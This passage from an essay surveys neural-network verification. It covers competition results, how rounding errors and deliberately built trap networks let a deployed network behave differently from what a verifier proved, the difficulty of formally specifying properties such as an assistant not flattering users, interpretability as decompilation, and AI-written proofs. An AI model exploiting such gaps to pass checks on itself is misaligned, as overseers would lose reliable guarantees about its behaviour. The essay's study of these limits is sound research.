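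Verifiers can check some properties of networks with over 100 million weights, but difficulty depends on the property and the network's design as well as on size. The benchmark's designers made the image transformers shallow and narrow so that verifiers might be able to check them, and those networks label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Even VGG-16 has about 3,000 times fewer weights than Llama 3.1 405B.

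Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify. One such network in the competition gets 83.5% of its test images right, and α,β-CROWN proved that 66.0% stay right when each pixel changes by up to 2/255. It reached no answer within 1,000 seconds on another 6.6%.

### How rounding has fooled verifiers

Most verifiers prove properties of the network as a mathematical function with exact numbers. But computers round numbers when they run the network, so its output can vary from one machine to another, as float32 sums do.

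Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that this matters in practice in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They took a network that a verifier had declared robust around certain inputs and efficiently found nearby inputs that violated that claim. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks whose behaviour depends on the precision of the arithmetic or the order of additions on the machine that runs them. A verifier can correctly prove that such a network is safe in exact arithmetic while the deployed network does something entirely different. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable.

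These networks were deliberately built as traps, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce one. But a guarantee is most useful when the supplier might be careless or dishonest, so the result is serious for anyone who wants to verify a stranger's network.

Rounding causes problems even among honest competitors. In earlier years, the competition accepted counterexamples that broke the rules by a small margin, so one verifier could prove a property, another could refute it, and the judges could count both as correct. In 2026 the organisers required a counterexample's input to meet the specification exactly. Eight of the 13 verifiers still gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, and NeuralSAT, another leading verifier, gave 94.

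The language model that wrote network weights from specifications could avoid rounding by using whole numbers, but gradient descent doesn't produce whole numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests tools that check a network's C code, including its rounding, on networks with up to 170,000 weights. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built an independent checker for the proofs that the verifier Marabou produces, so users don't have to trust Marabou. Such a proof is a certificate in the full sense, and the competition's organisers hope eventually to require one for every property that a verifier reports as proved.

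### What a verifier would have to prove about an assistant

Even if computers became fast enough to verify a large language model, someone would still have to specify the property to check. For example, to prove that an assistant never flatters its users, they would need a formula that is true of flattering answers and false of all others, and nobody has one.

Image researchers avoid having to define a cat by starting from a photograph that someone has already labelled. If the label is right, it should stay right when the pixels change too little for anyone to notice. This requirement is reasonable, but it covers only images nearly identical to labelled photographs. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* deliberately calls what verifiers check "properties" instead of "specifications".

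Even this is harder for text, since adding one "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. One benchmark in the competition handles this by using a language model to turn each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. A small network then classifies the lists, for instance to detect when a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. For each such question, the benchmark's designers generated rewordings and drew a box around the resulting lists. A verifier can then prove that the small network classifies every point in the box correctly. The proof covers only the small network, which has about 4,000 weights, and not the language model that produced the numbers or rewordings that fall outside the box.

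A second network could judge whether answers are flattering, like the graders that developers use in training. The competition includes a similar case, in which one network generates a picture of the road with a vehicle at a requested distance and another estimates the distance from the picture. The property to be proved is that the estimate is close to the requested distance. A proof shows that the two networks agree, but it would still hold if both misjudged the distance in the same way. Verifying an assistant against a grader would likewise show only that the grader accepts its answers.

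### Interpretability as decompilation

People who can't state a property in advance might still recognise a fault if they could read the network. Chris Olah has compared a network's weights to a program's binary and its activations to the contents of memory while the program runs. On this view, interpretability research is a form of decompilation, as it is in Steele's essay.

*DeCompCert* (Priya, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a working decompiler that reconstructs a C program from assembly code CompCert produced for ARM processors. The decompiler has nine stages, and many of them require guessing because compiling destroys information. Variable names can't be recovered, and the assembly doesn't record whether a function's input is a number or a memory address.

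A validator that has been proved correct checks each guess, so a wrong one does no harm. At one stage, for example, the validator runs CompCert's own translation on the guess and accepts the guess only if the result exactly matches the original assembly code. This is translation validation in reverse. Given the types of every function's inputs and outputs, the system reconstructed all 3,173 test cases. Without them, it reconstructed 82.4% and produced no certified program for the rest.

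Someone who guesses that a trained network runs a certain algorithm can't check the guess by compiling the algorithm and comparing the weights, because training didn't start from that algorithm. They have to compare behaviour instead. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) rewrites trained transformers as programs in RASP, the small language from which Tracr compiles networks, and removes as much of each program as it can. It then measures how often the program and the network give the same answer.

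A program can give the right answer on every sampled input and still be wrong on others, even when its code is readable. *Transformer Programs* are networks trained under restrictions that let researchers convert them into Python. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) examines nine tasks, such as labelling each item in a list with how often it appears. Some of the programs scored 100% on sampled tests but failed on counterexamples. For another task, ranking items by frequency, the analysis could explain particular answers but did not recover the full algorithm, even though all the Python code was available. The supposed Clock algorithm for modular addition calls for similar caution, because later researchers disputed it.

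Stronger checks currently exist only for small models. According to the survey in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), Gross and colleagues used an account of how a model works to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. Hadad and colleagues used a verifier to find circuits (small parts of a network) that provably agree with the whole network throughout a region of inputs.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) comes closer to a real language model. It describes a three-connection circuit for closing quotation marks in a model the size of GPT-2, verified on all of 1,280 chosen prompts. The researchers had failed to find a verifiable circuit in the original model, so they removed part of its arithmetic after training and replaced some of its attention heads with short programs. Part of what they verified was therefore their own code. They say they aren't trying to verify whole language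 models, and none of these results indicates how much of a modern assistant's behaviour a verified description could cover.

The biggest weakness of the analogy with decompilation is that a trained network may have no readable equivalent to recover. An engineer who decompiles a binary knows that somebody once wrote a program of readable length that does the same thing, so trying to reconstruct one isn't hopeless, even if the variable names end up different. The shortest accurate description of a trained network might be a simple algorithm, as for some arithmetic tasks, or it might be nearly as long as the weights.

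Even a perfect decompilation would describe only what the network does, not what anyone wanted it to do. But a person who reads the description can object to the network's behaviour, as people did when they learned that a classifier was recognising wolves by the snow in the photos. Decompilation can therefore help people find requirements nobody had thought to write down.

### Whether another design would be easier to read

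Yudkowsky and others often call trained networks "giant inscrutable matrices", which suggests that some other design would be easier to understand. One reply is that any system that predicted human writing as well as a large language model does would need comparable knowledge of the world, so it would be just as hard to understand. Matrices may even be the easiest to understand of the designs that could plausibly work, because researchers can read and copy every number in them and the calculation proceeds in orderly steps. A brain-like system whose parts fire at irregular times would be harder to study, and so would one that stored its knowledge in physical components.

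This argument is somewhat persuasive. It fits Lillicrap and Kording's point that a network has to learn very many specific facts, and decades of attempts to write such facts down as explicit rules produced nothing comparable to today's models.

Critics who accept that much still find fault with the structure. Networks often store several concepts in the same numbers, an effect called superposition, and their internal representations can be confused in ways that the subject doesn't require. One critic imagines a huge team of programmers writing a chatbot by hand in Python. The program would contain a chess engine, an algebra package, a routine for checking rhymes and a list of facts. If someone changed the entry "penguins live in Antarctica" to Canada, the chatbot would put penguins into its poems about Canada. Anyone could find the part they needed, even though nobody could read the whole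 program.

The thought experiment doesn't show that such a program is possible, but it does show that a system can be enormous and still legible, as the Linux kernel is. The reply is therefore a successful argument against the hope for a short and simple AI, but it doesn't rule out a much better organised AI with the same knowledge.

Others argue from security engineering that people get secure systems by restricting how they build them, and seldom by building something arbitrary and proving it safe afterwards. Even a tiny program can raise a question that mathematicians can't answer for decades. For example, nobody has proved that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd (the Collatz problem). A careful programmer would avoid writing anything whose safety depended on such a question, but gradient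 descent has no mechanism for avoiding one. A more hopeful view is that people could accept being unable to read a network's knowledge as long as they could read its goals. That requires the goals to occupy a separate part of the network, which ordinary training does not ensure.

### What cheaper proofs change

Recent work on verified compilers shows that AI has made proofs much easier to produce. The paper that introduced translation validation in 1998 demonstrated it on a single program. *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* (2026) describes a system that produces a machine-checked certificate that a blockchain program's compiled code implements its source. It succeeded on every program the researchers tried, including some with nested loops, without changes to the source code.

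AI has also made verifiers easier to build. Over two months, two people had Anthropic's Claude write Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition. It settled 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, and none of its answers turned out to be wrong.

This removes one excuse for leaving software unproved. When a proof took several person-years, it made sense to write formal requirements only for things like flight controls. If a proof takes a few days of computing, writing them becomes worthwhile for ordinary programs, including the code around a neural network that limits what the network can do. By 2025, off-the-shelf language models could produce a proved program for 82% of a large set of specifications in Dafny, a language designed for such proofs.

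Each of those tasks came with a formal specification, and each blockchain program came with its source. AI provers make it easier to show that something meets a requirement, but they don't supply the requirement. OpenAI's rule against flattery by an assistant is still a paragraph of English, and a prover can't start work on it until someone decides exactly which answers the rule forbids. Even with a precise requirement, trained networks may be hard to verify. The proof for the Luhn network was short because a language model had designed the weights around a simple sum, and a trained network of the same size might not have a proof that short.
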